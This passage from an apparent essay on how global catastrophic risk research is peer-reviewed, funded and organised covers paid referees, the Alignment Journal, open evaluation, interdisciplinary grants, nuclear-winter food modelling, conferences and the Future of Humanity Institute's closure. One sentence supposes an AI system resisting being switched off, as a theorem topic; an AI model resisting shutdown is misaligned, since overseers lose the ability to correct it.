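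More recently, some journals have tried paying referees to make reviewing faster or more useful. In a trial published in 2025, *Critical Care Medicine* offered some referees $250. About 50% of them delivered a review, compared with 42% of those offered nothing, and the paid reviews were no better. *Biology Open* paid a group of referees £220 per review and reached first decisions in under five working days on average, compared with about 38 days for its usual process.

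AI may also help. At ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, a language model suggested improvements to about 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. Of the referees who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and assessors who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each paper a clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. Survey participants rated the AI reviews as more technically accurate than the human ones. Neither result shows how many serious errors the AI would find in a paper on an unprecedented catastrophe.

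Most of this evidence comes from medicine and computer science, where a referee can check whether a trial was randomised or whether a program runs. Many GCR papers are conceptual arguments or estimates that nobody can yet compare with events. Referees have less to check in such papers, so they probably don't find a larger share of the errors than referees in medicine and computer science do.

### Why a small field strains peer review

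In a small field, referees, authors and editors are often the same people. Jehn and colleagues thank four people for comments on drafts of their review, including Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors in the literature it covers, and David Reinstein, the founder of The Unjournal. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in public, and Jehn and colleagues recommend it as an option. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main donors, funded the study. None of this is improper, and Jehn and colleagues disclose both the funding and the help. But an editor who wanted a referee with no connection to the study would have had to rule out many of the people who know the literature best.

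Such overlap makes anonymity hard to keep, because when only six people work on a topic, anyone who knows them can usually guess who wrote a paper. Referees may also be gentle with someone who will soon judge their work or grant application. Editors can favour themselves and their colleagues. In 2021 Alexandre Scanff and colleagues identified a group of biomedical journals in which a few authors, often members of the editorial board, had written a disproportionate share of the papers.

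Shared blind spots may do more damage than favouritism, because honest referees have them too. Suppose a paper contains ten errors, four of which depend on an assumption that everyone in the field accepts. A referee from the field misses those four and has a 50% chance of finding each of the other six, so finds three on average. A referee from outside the field has a 30% chance of finding each of the ten, and also finds three on average.

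Three insiders will find 6 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 5.3 errors, between them. Replacing one of them with an outsider who is no better at finding errors raises the total to about 6.2. A group made up only of insiders can never find more than six, however large it is.

The referees' reports on Jehn and colleagues' study are public, so anyone can see what peer review contributed. In the first report, from January 2025, the referee answered a standard list of questions, mostly with "yes" or "absolutely". The second arrived in March, the authors replied to both within a week, and the paper appeared in July.

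Both referees mainly asked for additions. The first suggested a comparison with other sub-fields that had become established disciplines. The second wanted more on the anti-nuclear movements after the Second World War, an indication of which works had been most influential, and more examples from policy. The published paper covers all of this and describes climate science and disaster risk reduction as models to learn from.

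The second referee also corrected the claim about the origins of the field's focus on AI. Neither referee mentions running the paper's public code or re-sorting a sample of the documents. They improved the text and approved the paper, but they seem to have checked little of the analysis. This is common in many journals, and most of them keep their reports private, so readers don't learn how much the referees checked.

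### Whether the field needs its own journal

Jehn and colleagues found no journal that covers the full breadth of GCR research. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish many of the papers, but among the review's topic clusters, *Futures* appeared only in the one for founding texts, and *AI & Society* only in those on AI and on how people reason about risk. A food researcher and an AI researcher who each read the usual journal for their own topic would rarely see each other's work.

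Jehn and colleagues consider *Futures* the closest thing to a GCR journal but criticise its broad scope and paywall, and note that many scientists dislike its publisher, Elsevier. They suggest a diamond open-access journal, which charges neither readers nor authors and so needs outside funding. They mention one option, the *Peer Community Journal*, which publishes preprints that groups of researchers have already reviewed and recommended.

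They also say that the field may still be too small to justify its own journal, and that an interdisciplinary field might build more connections by publishing in other fields' journals.

A rough count can test the first doubt. The field produces about 150 documents a year, including books and reports as well as papers. The table shows what a new journal might receive. All the percentages are invented, and each paper sent to referees gets two reviews.

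| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents suitable as journal articles | 60 (40%) | 90 (60%) | 120 (80%) |
| Submitted to the new journal | 9 (15%) | 30 (33%) | 60 (50%) |
| Sent to referees (two-thirds) | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Reports needed | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Accepted (half of those reviewed) | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The Directory of Open Access Journals, a widely used list of reputable free journals, requires at least five research articles a year. A GCR journal would fall short in the low case but pass easily in the other two. The result depends mainly on how many authors would choose an unproven journal with no impact factor. A philosopher applying for university posts might reasonably prefer a known philosophy journal. But the journal might also attract work left out of the count, such as forum posts that their authors would turn into papers if they had somewhere to submit them.

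Finding enough referees is harder within a single topic than across the whole field. Suppose six of the twenty papers in the middle case concern food after a catastrophe, and twenty people in the field can judge them. If five of them write a paper together, fifteen possible referees are left. If those five have recently written papers with half of the fifteen, seven or eight remain. Twelve reports a year is a light load for eight people, but the same few would judge nearly every paper on the subject, and their own papers would go to people whose work they had just judged.

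An editor who also invited agronomists and food scientists would have hundreds of possible referees. On these figures, the field probably produces enough papers to fill a small journal but has too few researchers to review them without outside referees.

The second doubt is weaker if a journal takes only ten of ninety suitable papers, because the other eighty can still appear elsewhere. But if those ten included the best crop models, food scientists would be less likely to see them. A new journal could avoid most of this conflict by specialising in comparisons of several risks, methods for estimating their probabilities, and corrections of earlier estimates. It would then get fewer submissions, perhaps too few to meet the directory's minimum, so it is sensible to start with something smaller than a journal.

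### What new journals have chosen to do

The nearest recent example is the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment that its organisers first announced as "coming soon". In October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. Its home page that month listed four papers under review, with three of the nine referee places filled. It is too early to say whether the journal will find enough referees.

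The organisers consider referees' attention the scarcest resource in publishing. The Alignment Journal has published one payment scheme that starts at $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review earns double, and a referee who finishes before the four-week deadline gets another $100 for each week saved. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. The organisers expect to change the scheme as they learn, and think an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable. At that rate, refereeing would cost the middle GCR journal in the table about $60,000 a year, since it sends out twenty papers a year for review.

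For each accepted paper, a referee also writes a short public review that explains its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The organisers tried this with the 2025 proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference. They had feared arguments between authors and referees, but there were very few. Such reviews would suit GCR research well. For example, a ministry that wanted to cite an estimate of volcanic risk could read that the eruption data were sound but the economic model was speculative.

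At the Alignment Journal, referees stay anonymous during the review, and by default the journal names them if it accepts the paper. Editors usually invite at most one referee whom the authors suggest. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a paper they see on the website, and the journal also uses language models to look for referees, since a young field has no large database of them. These measures could widen the pool, but self-nominated referees may already care about a paper's conclusion.

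The organisers acknowledge that editors might pay their friends, that some government staff and foreign students can't accept money, and that outsiders might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket donations. Referees could also still get a good paper rejected unfairly while remaining anonymous. The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* suggests another limit, since payments of $250 brought in more reviews but not better ones. Unlike that journal, the Alignment Journal plans to pay according to the quality of reviews, which might work if editors can recognise good ones.

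The Alignment Journal's senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, as well as people from alignment research organisations. The journal will assess papers for correctness, for insight into intelligent systems and for value, which means that a paper must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. An outside mathematician can judge whether a proof is correct, but mostly insiders will judge what alignment researchers should read, so the community's fashions could again influence what gets published. However, the journal invites refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees, which should help to correct this.

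The journal's scope is narrow. A paper's main claim has to remain significant without any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark. The journal is currently unlikely to review work on the governance or social effects of AI. It could therefore publish a theorem about when an AI system will resist being switched off, but probably not an estimate of how likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe.

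In its first announcement, the Alignment Journal promised to publish its turnaround times, its referees' workload and how satisfied its authors were. It also said the project could fail by becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck". The promised figures would help anyone planning a GCR journal more than further argument would, and they should start to appear within a year or two.

Two other journals publish work on disasters, but their aims differ from those of most GCR researchers. *Apocalyptica* comes from a centre for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg University and is free to read. ThePrint's *Want to know how the world ends* describes its first issue, which has six research articles, book reviews and a lecture by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. The editors ask what it has meant, and will mean, to live through the end times. The journal would have suitable referees for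 a history of ideas about extinction, but not for a model of grain stocks.

The *Journal of Disaster Studies* is closer to the field. Penn Press' *Journal of Disaster Studies launches first open-access issue* describes it as the first journal devoted entirely to interdisciplinary disaster studies. It appears twice a year and covers earthquakes, pandemics, climate change and war. Its nine editors work in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea, so no single group controls it. It favours interpretive research into how people experience and govern disasters, which would suit scholars in Beard and Torres's third wave better than those who estimate probabilities.

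The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, which employs one of the editors, pays for the journal to be free. This arrangement is common, but it puts a journal's funding at risk if a single supporter loses interest.

LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (August 2026) announced another journal that is free to read and charges authors nothing. It serves a specialism whose members share methods, such as formal logic and probability theory, so a referee in one part of it can usually follow a paper from another. GCR researchers have no common training of this kind. A volcanologist and an ethicist on the same editorial board would each have to trust the other's judgement on about half the papers. The journal does cover decision theory and formal ethics, so it could take some of the more abstract GCR work.

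### Other disciplines' journals, special issues and open evaluation

Established journals offer referees who have no stake in the GCR field and whose approval carries the most weight with scientists in neighbouring fields. However, these journals are often slow. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon found in 2013 that papers took an average of nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and eighteen in business and economics. Earlier research on novelty suggests that referees at these journals may also reject unfamiliar work.

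Referees may properly check only part of a paper that crosses disciplines. If a volcanology journal receives a paper on how an eruption would affect world trade, its referees will check the eruption carefully and may accept the economics on trust. The authors can help by asking the editor to include an economist among the referees.

A special issue is a set of papers on one theme that a journal publishes together, usually under guest editors. GCR researchers have published this way before, including in *Futures* in 2018. A special issue lets them publish together on a topic without having to set up and run a permanent journal, but guest editors often invite people they know. Poor supervision can do more harm. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, many of them from special issues that organised fraudsters had exploited.

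Publishing in a special issue on another subject may help the field more than publishing in a journal on global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues published their review in a special issue of *Earth System Dynamics* on Earth's resilience, which made it visible to scientists who don't read such journals.

Preprints make research public immediately, and authors can still submit it to a journal. Scholarly search engines miss forum posts, so outsiders would find these more easily if their authors also put them on a preprint server, which takes little extra effort.

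Forum readers can find errors quickly when enough of them care. In 2010 *Science* published a peer-reviewed paper claiming that a bacterium could use arsenic in place of phosphorus in its DNA. The microbiologist Rosie Redfield described serious flaws in the paper on her blog within days, later experiments failed to confirm the claim, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2025. Most work gets no such attention. Fewer than one in ten preprints on bioRxiv, the main server for biology, had received a public comment there by 2019. The Alignment Journal similarly complains that only the most popular posts on alignment forums are likely to get deep expert review.

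Some researchers doubt that journals would do better. One commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal, had published a few physics papers and received only one useful correction from peer review, for a typo in an equation. The commenter thought peer review mainly served to guard status. This is one person's experience, and the studies of medical papers found modest improvements, but it is consistent with the evidence that referees miss most errors.

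Open evaluation is meant to combine the speed of a preprint with the scrutiny of a referee. The Unjournal selects research that is already online, pays evaluators to report on it, and publishes their reports and ratings with any response from the authors. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so authors can still submit to a journal. Critical reports stay public, whereas a paper rejected by one journal can be published in another whose readers never learn of the problem. But The Unjournal concentrates on quantitative social science and would need new evaluators to cover much of GCR research. It also faces the problem that led to *eLife* losing its impact factor, since an appointment committee may not know how to interpret a rating.

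Some work should be reviewed before it is made public. In 2011 two teams made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone build a weapon. After months of debate, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, and the journals published both papers in full. People still disagree about that outcome, but the debate was possible only because the papers were not yet public. GCR researchers who describe new ways to cause a catastrophe need a confidential review before they post anything, including a preprint.

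The table compares the routes. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested the routes against one another on GCR papers.

| Route | Finding errors | Speed | Reach | Risk of insularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated GCR journal | Good for comparisons of risks; weak on technical models without outside referees | Months, perhaps less if it pays referees | The field, and officials who need a citable source | High if editors and referees come from a few organisations |
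| Journal of an established discipline | Good for the part of a paper that belongs to the discipline | Often nine months or more | Researchers in that discipline | Low |
| Special issue | Depends on the guest editors | Follows the issue's deadline | The host journal's readers | Medium, or low if outsiders edit it |
| Preprint with paid open evaluation | Potentially good, and readers can check the reports | Public at once, with reports later | Anyone who searches, though few employers count it | Depends on who chooses the evaluators |
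| Forum post | Good for a few popular posts, poor for the rest | Hours or days | Mostly the forum's own readers | High |

A researcher can use more than one route for the same paper. A team with a new model of harvests after an eruption could post a preprint, ask for an open evaluation, and send the paper to a food science journal. Others could read the findings immediately, and agronomists would still judge the model. No established journal has the right referees for a comparison of volcanic and pandemic risk, so paid public evaluation by a volcanologist, an epidemiologist and a statistician may be the most reliable check available.

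Jehn and colleagues also suggest a curated space for GCR papers on a preprint server. This would cost much less than a journal and wouldn't take papers away from other disciplines. Each year, its editors could commission evaluations of the ten or fifteen most important papers, with at least one evaluator per paper from outside the field. They would also learn how many good submissions arrive and how many outsiders agree to review them, the two numbers that matter most in deciding whether to start a journal.

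## Conferences and research across disciplines

Few people know enough to write a comparison of volcanic and pandemic risk on their own. The authors usually have to come from several disciplines, and they must find one another and learn to work together before referees have a paper to review.

In multidisciplinary research, specialists work on the same topic but keep their own concepts and methods. A book on pandemics with one chapter by a virologist and another by a historian is multidisciplinary. In interdisciplinary research, the specialists share concepts and methods. The virologist and the historian might build a single model in which people's past reactions to quarantine affect how fast a virus spreads. An editor can assemble the book by inviting contributors, but the model takes longer because the virologist and the historian have to agree on what counts as a reaction, how to measure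 it and how much evidence is enough.

Separate chapters suit a reader who wants an overview of the dangers, but reading one chapter on smoke and another on wheat is not enough to work out how many people would starve after a nuclear war.

### Why specialists struggle to work together

Disciplines have different standards of proof. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong no more than about once in 3.5 million tries, while many psychologists accept one in twenty. Historians look for independent documents that agree, and seldom calculate such a figure. Each standard suits the evidence available, since historians can't run an experiment for another year to get more data, as physicists can.

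Claire Craig, whose paper Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarise, saw a similar difference between scientists and politicians. Politicians worry about failing to act when they should have, whereas scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that isn't robust. A team advising a ministry on engineered pathogens has to decide which mistake would be worse before it can agree on a conclusion.

Lantsoght (2025), in *Developing interdisciplinary proposals and projects*, advises interdisciplinary teams to agree on definitions at the start, because even "risk" and "vulnerability" can mean different things in different disciplines. Engineers often use "risk" to mean the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage. Many economists, following Frank Knight, use it only when the probabilities are known, so for them an unprecedented catastrophe involves uncertainty rather than risk.

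Research across disciplines is also poorly rewarded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, point out that people on joint projects need a lot of time to build relationships and a common language, and may publish less as a result. A crop scientist who spends six months learning to use climate data may have nothing from that time to show an appointment committee.

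The historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting in which people from different disciplines cooperate without agreeing on everything. He borrowed the idea from anthropologists, who had studied how peoples without a common language develop a simple one, a pidgin, to trade. One of his examples was the radar laboratory at MIT during the Second World War, where physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields and radio engineers in terms of circuits. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned to describe complicated microwave parts as simple equivalent circuits, which the engineers could use without solving field equations.

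The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described another solution, which they called interactional expertise. Someone who has it can discuss a specialism fluently with its practitioners but can't do the research. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

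A person with this skill would make a good leader for a project on several risks. But the test also shows a danger for a field with many generalists, where outsiders could easily mistake someone who talks well about a model for someone who can find its errors.

### Whether funders penalise mixed proposals

Bromham and colleagues tested the common complaint that interdisciplinary projects have trouble getting money. They analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research codes and say what percentage of the project belonged to each code they chose.

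From these codes, Bromham and colleagues calculated an "interdisciplinary distance" between 0 and 1, using a measure that ecologists had developed for biodiversity. The score rises when a project is spread more evenly across its subjects and when those subjects are further apart. A project that joins biology and art therefore scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics. The curve they fitted to the results was:

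chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × distance))

This gives a 20.5% chance of funding at a distance of 0, 17.4% at 0.5 and 14.7% at 1. The most mixed proposals were thus more than a quarter less likely to be funded than the narrowest. The pattern appeared in nearly all research fields and remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the number of collaborators and the type of university. However, they could not compare the quality of the proposals, and they acknowledge that mixed ones might be weaker on average.

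A European scheme had a different result. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, studied 1,928 applications to COST, which funds research networks. More than 3,000 reviewers had scored the applications, and a proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity made no significant difference to its score. COST does not make applicants choose a disciplinary panel. Each proposal instead names up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise (Seeber, 2022, *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*).

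The comparison suggests that panels are part of the problem, but COST also funds different things from the Australian scheme. Reviewers may expect a European network to be broad and still dislike breadth in a small team's project. Oxley (2025) provides more direct evidence in *Partial and particularistic*, based on observing grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewing their members. Individual assessors tended to judge only part of a proposal and to favour their own field's ways of thinking, and panel discussion could reinforce this.

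Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, adds that specialists may not know how to assess a team's plan for combining its results. A volcanologist and an economist reviewing a proposal might, like journal referees, each approve their own half without checking whether the economic model can use the eruption data.

### Food supply after a nuclear war

Research on famine in a nuclear winter, when soot high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight, shows where such gaps appear. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues examined six war scenarios producing 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot. They entered these amounts into a climate model, used the resulting weather to simulate major crops and wild-caught fish, and estimated how much food people would have. A trade model can then estimate which countries could still buy grain and from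 whom.

| Stage | What its specialists can check | What they usually take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Fires and smoke | How much fuel cities contain, and how high smoke from large wildfires rises | Which weapons hit which targets |
| Climate | Whether the model reproduces the cooling after eruptions such as Pinatubo in 1991 | The amount of soot and its height |
| Crops and fish | Whether the model matches past harvests and trials in cold or shade | Temperature, sunlight and rainfall |
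| Trade and diet | How governments and prices reacted in earlier food crises | The harvest in each country |

The soot estimate matters most, and crop scientists can do little to check it. Xia and colleagues estimate that world food production would fall by about 7% in their smallest scenario and about 90% in their largest. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the team had assumed too little fuel and the wrong kind of fire. The dispute continues, and in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided.

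Other problems arise when one model's output is used as another's input. A monthly average temperature may be all a climate modeller needs, but a few cold nights that barely change the average can ruin a rice harvest if they come during flowering. The crop modeller may not know what the average leaves out. The combined result could then be wrong even if each half of the study passes peer review in its own discipline.

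Crop models often assume farmers still have their usual seed, fuel and fertiliser, and a trade model may assume ports still work. A nuclear war could destroy fertiliser plants and ports as well as harvests. Xia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assuming that international trade stops, which is simple but probably too pessimistic for the smaller wars.

Sometimes one person notices a connection by reading the research in two fields. At a Stanford conference in 2023, Florian Jehn of ALLFED discussed how present environmental policy would affect the survivors of a nuclear war. According to *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, he pointed out that the extra nitrogen from today's overuse of fertiliser could feed crops once factories stopped making fertiliser. Limiting climate change could also increase the temperature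 drop after a war.

Errors build up along the chain. Suppose each of four stages could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all the errors are in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If they are independent, they partly cancel and a typical error is nearer a factor of 2^√4, or 4. Real errors don't multiply this neatly, since a harvest can't fall by more than 100%. But a trade modeller who receives only a best estimate of each harvest can't tell how uncertain it is.

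The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covered every step from detonation to effects on society. Its committee came from many disciplines and assessed existing research without doing its own modelling. The National Academies concluded that uncertainties compound from one step to the next and, together with missing data and poorly tested models, severely limit how precisely the effects of any particular war can be predicted.

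The National Academies also recommended model intercomparison projects, in which several teams run the same scenario and compare results. These projects are good at revealing disagreements within a discipline, but at least some of them would have to follow one scenario from the fires to the food supply to find errors between disciplines.

### What disaster research added

Early GCR researchers mostly asked what could go wrong and how likely it was. Disaster researchers had learned to also ask how exposed and vulnerable people were. In 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti, while a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 in Chile, although it released some 500 times as much energy. Chile had strict building codes, and Haiti's earthquake struck close to a crowded capital full of weak buildings.

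Disaster researchers split risk into hazard (the damaging event), exposure (the people and things in its way) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). They often write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Few people put real numbers into this formula, but it shows that a large hazard does no damage if nothing is exposed to it. Climate researchers have more recently added response, meaning what people do about the danger, because a bad response can increase the risk.

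In the nuclear war example, the hazard is soot and cold, and nearly everyone is exposed because nearly everyone depends on harvests. Vulnerability depends on food stores, income and imports. Some responses, such as rationing, would save lives, but others, such as a ban on grain exports, might protect one country while starving another.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this approach to existential risk in 2018. Their "boring apocalypses", as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe them, are slow declines of civilisation without any spectacular hazard. Also in 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues sorted catastrophes by which critical systems fail and how the damage spreads. Their method can reveal weaknesses that matter in several kinds of catastrophe. Emergency food, for example, would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

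In *Afterword*, the closing chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard (2023) describes a move from studying separate risks to studying the connected drivers of one overall risk. Beard argues that the design of critical infrastructure makes asteroids and volcanoes far more dangerous than they need to be. The paper by Mani and colleagues on eruptions near shipping lanes and undersea cables is an example, because a volcanologist who looked only at eruption size would miss most of that danger.

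The approach suits some dangers better than others. Stronger buildings and larger food stores would make little difference if an asteroid 100 kilometres wide hit the Earth. Terrorists can look for weak points and design a weapon to exploit them, so hazard and vulnerability are not separate in that case. The wider view also makes it harder to define where the field ends, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept. If poverty, weak hospitals and fragile ports are all drivers of global risk, research on much of public policy could count as GCR research.

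### What the conferences have produced

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, and many of the conference papers appeared in the 2018 special issue of *Futures*. CSER lists fourteen papers and an editorial in the issue, covering subjects as different as ecosystem collapse, chemical weapons, criminal prosecutions after disasters and the resilience of Korean cities. One paper recommended a cross-party group in the UK Parliament to represent future generations, and its authors launched the group in January 2018.

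Most of the papers deal with one danger or one area of policy, so the issue is more multidisciplinary than interdisciplinary. It still put several lines of work in one place, including the papers by Liu and colleagues and by Avin and colleagues. Many chapters of *The Era of Global Risk* began at the centre's 2020 conference. Beard lists volcanologists, lawyers, economists and NASA's Planetary Defense Officer among the book's authors and editors.

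The conference continues. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* advertised two days on governance, with sessions on climate breakdown, AI and health security. Standard tickets cost £120 and student tickets £60.

Stanford's conference series has changed more. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) held one of its early conferences in April 2021, according to Founders Pledge. For the third, in 2023, the organisers wanted speakers from a wider range of disciplines and institutions than such meetings usually attract. Dan Zimmer, a Stanford researcher, argued in SERI's account that choices about survival should not belong to "a small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists". SERI published proceedings for the 2023 and 2024 conferences.

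In 2025 and 2026 SERI organised one-day symposia, mainly with experts from the San Francisco Bay Area. It divided the programme for 3 April 2026 into sessions of 30 to 45 minutes on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, AI and geopolitics, energy, and biodefence. This format is multidisciplinary, since specialists hear about one another's subjects but do any joint thinking during the breaks. People elsewhere could register to watch online, and there was a poster session, but a meeting of mostly invited local speakers gives an unknown researcher in another country less chance to present a paper.

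Other recent meetings cover some of the same topics. The call for papers for *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, a conference in Leuven in June 2026, included questions about what "existential risk" means and how to assign probabilities to events that have never happened. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026*, held by a different Cambridge centre, was for business managers and policymakers as well as academics. A GCR researcher would probably meet more new people there than at a conference on existential risk.

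### Mapping how risks spread

A workshop can produce joint work more directly than a series of talks. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, ‘watchpoints’, and interventions*, tried this with threats to health in the United Kingdom. They recruited twelve experts in each of air quality, biosecurity and food security. They wanted cognitive diversity, or differences in how people think, so they used staff web pages to estimate how much of each candidate's expertise was political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental.

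Before the first workshops, the organisers asked each expert for three short accounts of how a chain of events might damage people's health. The organisers merged similar accounts into maps, which the experts then corrected together using shared drawing software. The experts also added possible interventions and "watchpoints", sources of data that would show whether a chain had begun. They scored each chain for likelihood and impact and, in each subject, studied the four that scored highly on both.

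In the last stage, the experts judged whether measures from one subject would help or harm the other two. They thought 34 of the 49 biosecurity measures would also help food security and 9 would help air quality, but nobody measured these effects. Lower demand for animal products, for example, could help with both disease and food supply. Three separate groups of specialists might have missed such overlaps.

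Over seven workshops, the 36 experts and 14 project members mapped 39 chains of events and listed 681 watchpoints and interventions. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that the air quality group had plenty of environmental and political expertise but less in law, economics and technology, and that participants often preferred to discuss problems then in the news, such as labour shortages, and neglected others, such as cyber risks from AI. The maps also largely left out how several risks can combine, and the measures that would help with several risks tended to be vague about who should carry them out.

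Expertise is also an imperfect measure of how people think. Two economists from rival schools may disagree more than an economist and a lawyer who have spent years advising the same ministry. The study had no less varied group doing the same exercise for comparison, so it can't show whether the careful selection improved the maps.

The method could still help GCR researchers. In a similar exercise on nuclear war, fire scientists, farmers, shipping managers and grain traders could map the chain of effects together and mark every point where one person's output becomes another's assumption. Modellers would then know which connections to test. The maps give no probabilities, so researchers would still need structured expert forecasts.

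### Whether meetings change later research

There is fairly good evidence that contact at meetings leads to collaboration. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) reports on four conferences where the organisers assigned participants to sessions. Pairs who went on to collaborate had spent 63% more effective time together than other pairs. People who already shared interests might have ended up in the same sessions, so the researchers also tested whether the contact itself led to collaboration by comparing one conference's schedule with alternatives that the organisers could have used.

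In 2017 Kevin Boudreau and colleagues reported similar evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned medical researchers at Harvard to different rooms during a 90-minute event about a grant. Two researchers who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for the grant together than two who had not, although few pairs did so in either case.

The evidence on citations is weaker. *Comments are welcome* (2020) summarises a study of large American mathematics meetings between 1990 and 2009, which found that mathematicians were more likely to cite people who had attended the same conference. It also reports that citations between Allied and Central Powers scientists fell when the Central Powers scientists were barred from international conferences during and after the First World War. But the war had also disrupted the delivery of journals and left many people unwilling to credit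 a former enemy.

*Building connections* (2019) found that younger scholars at international, interdisciplinary conferences collected contacts more actively than established scholars did. Offering cheap student tickets may therefore do more for future collaboration than inviting another famous speaker.

None of these studies concerned GCR meetings, and the accounts from Cambridge and Stanford describe talks and publications without following what participants did next. Oliver and colleagues don't report whether their experts later worked together either. The Cambridge centre could find out whether its 2016 meeting led to work across disciplines by comparing people who attended with people who applied but didn't come, and counting how often each group later cited or wrote with researchers from other disciplines. It should count links to outsiders separately from links between people who already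 knew one another, because a conference that mainly attracts the existing community may make it more closely knit and more insular. GCR researchers could also organise sessions at large geoscience or public health conferences, where most of the audience would never attend a meeting on catastrophic risk.

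## Research institutes, funding and independence

Two researchers who meet at a conference and decide to model a famine together need salaries before they have a paper for a journal to judge. An institute can pay them for the two years the work takes, and keep paying them if the model fails.

Institutes also train newcomers. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford began offering young researchers two-year posts and funding doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. In the institute's final report, Sandberg explains that applicants for its jobs had often been too focused on narrow topics.

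An institute also gives outsiders such as insurers a place to bring problems they would be unlikely to take to a journal. The reinsurer Amlin came to the Oxford institute because insurers all relied on the same few catastrophe models, so one flaw could hurt the whole industry at once.

People who work together at an institute for ten years remember which ideas failed and which experts to consult on a subject such as volcanoes. Much of this knowledge is lost when the institute closes. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* are still online, but they rarely explain why researchers dropped a project.

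### University centres, non-profits and government programmes

A university centre hires under its university's rules and can usually teach the university's students. An independent non-profit answers to its own board. In a government-commissioned programme, a public body sets a question and pays a research organisation to answer it. The entries in the table are judgements based on the cases that follow.

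| | University centre | Independent non-profit | Government-commissioned programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Needs the support of both donors and the university | Needs the support of donors | Good until the contract ends |
| Freedom to choose topics | High, within the university's rules on hiring | High, if donors agree | Low, because the government sets the question |
| Access to students | Direct, and it can offer degrees | Through internships and fellowships | Little |
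| Standing with other scientists | Helped by the university's name | Depends on its own publications | High with officials, mixed with scientists |

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford set up the institute in 2005 with money from the entrepreneur James Martin, initially for three years. It began with only three researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom, and they took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Sandberg quotes a complaint from those years that a shortage of unrestricted money made staff "chase academic funding pots".

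Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of the institute's money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums Sandberg lists add up to a little over £4 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times as much as the earlier funders combined. The institute grew to about 40 staff.

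The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford never spent a large part of its 2018 grant. Its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 the Faculty froze the institute's recruitment and fundraising. Staff once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

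Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He warns that his account is not unbiased, and admits that the institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would come across. Oxford's press office did not explain the freeze to reporters, saying only that the university had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, which Oxford condemned, but the freeze had begun about three years earlier.

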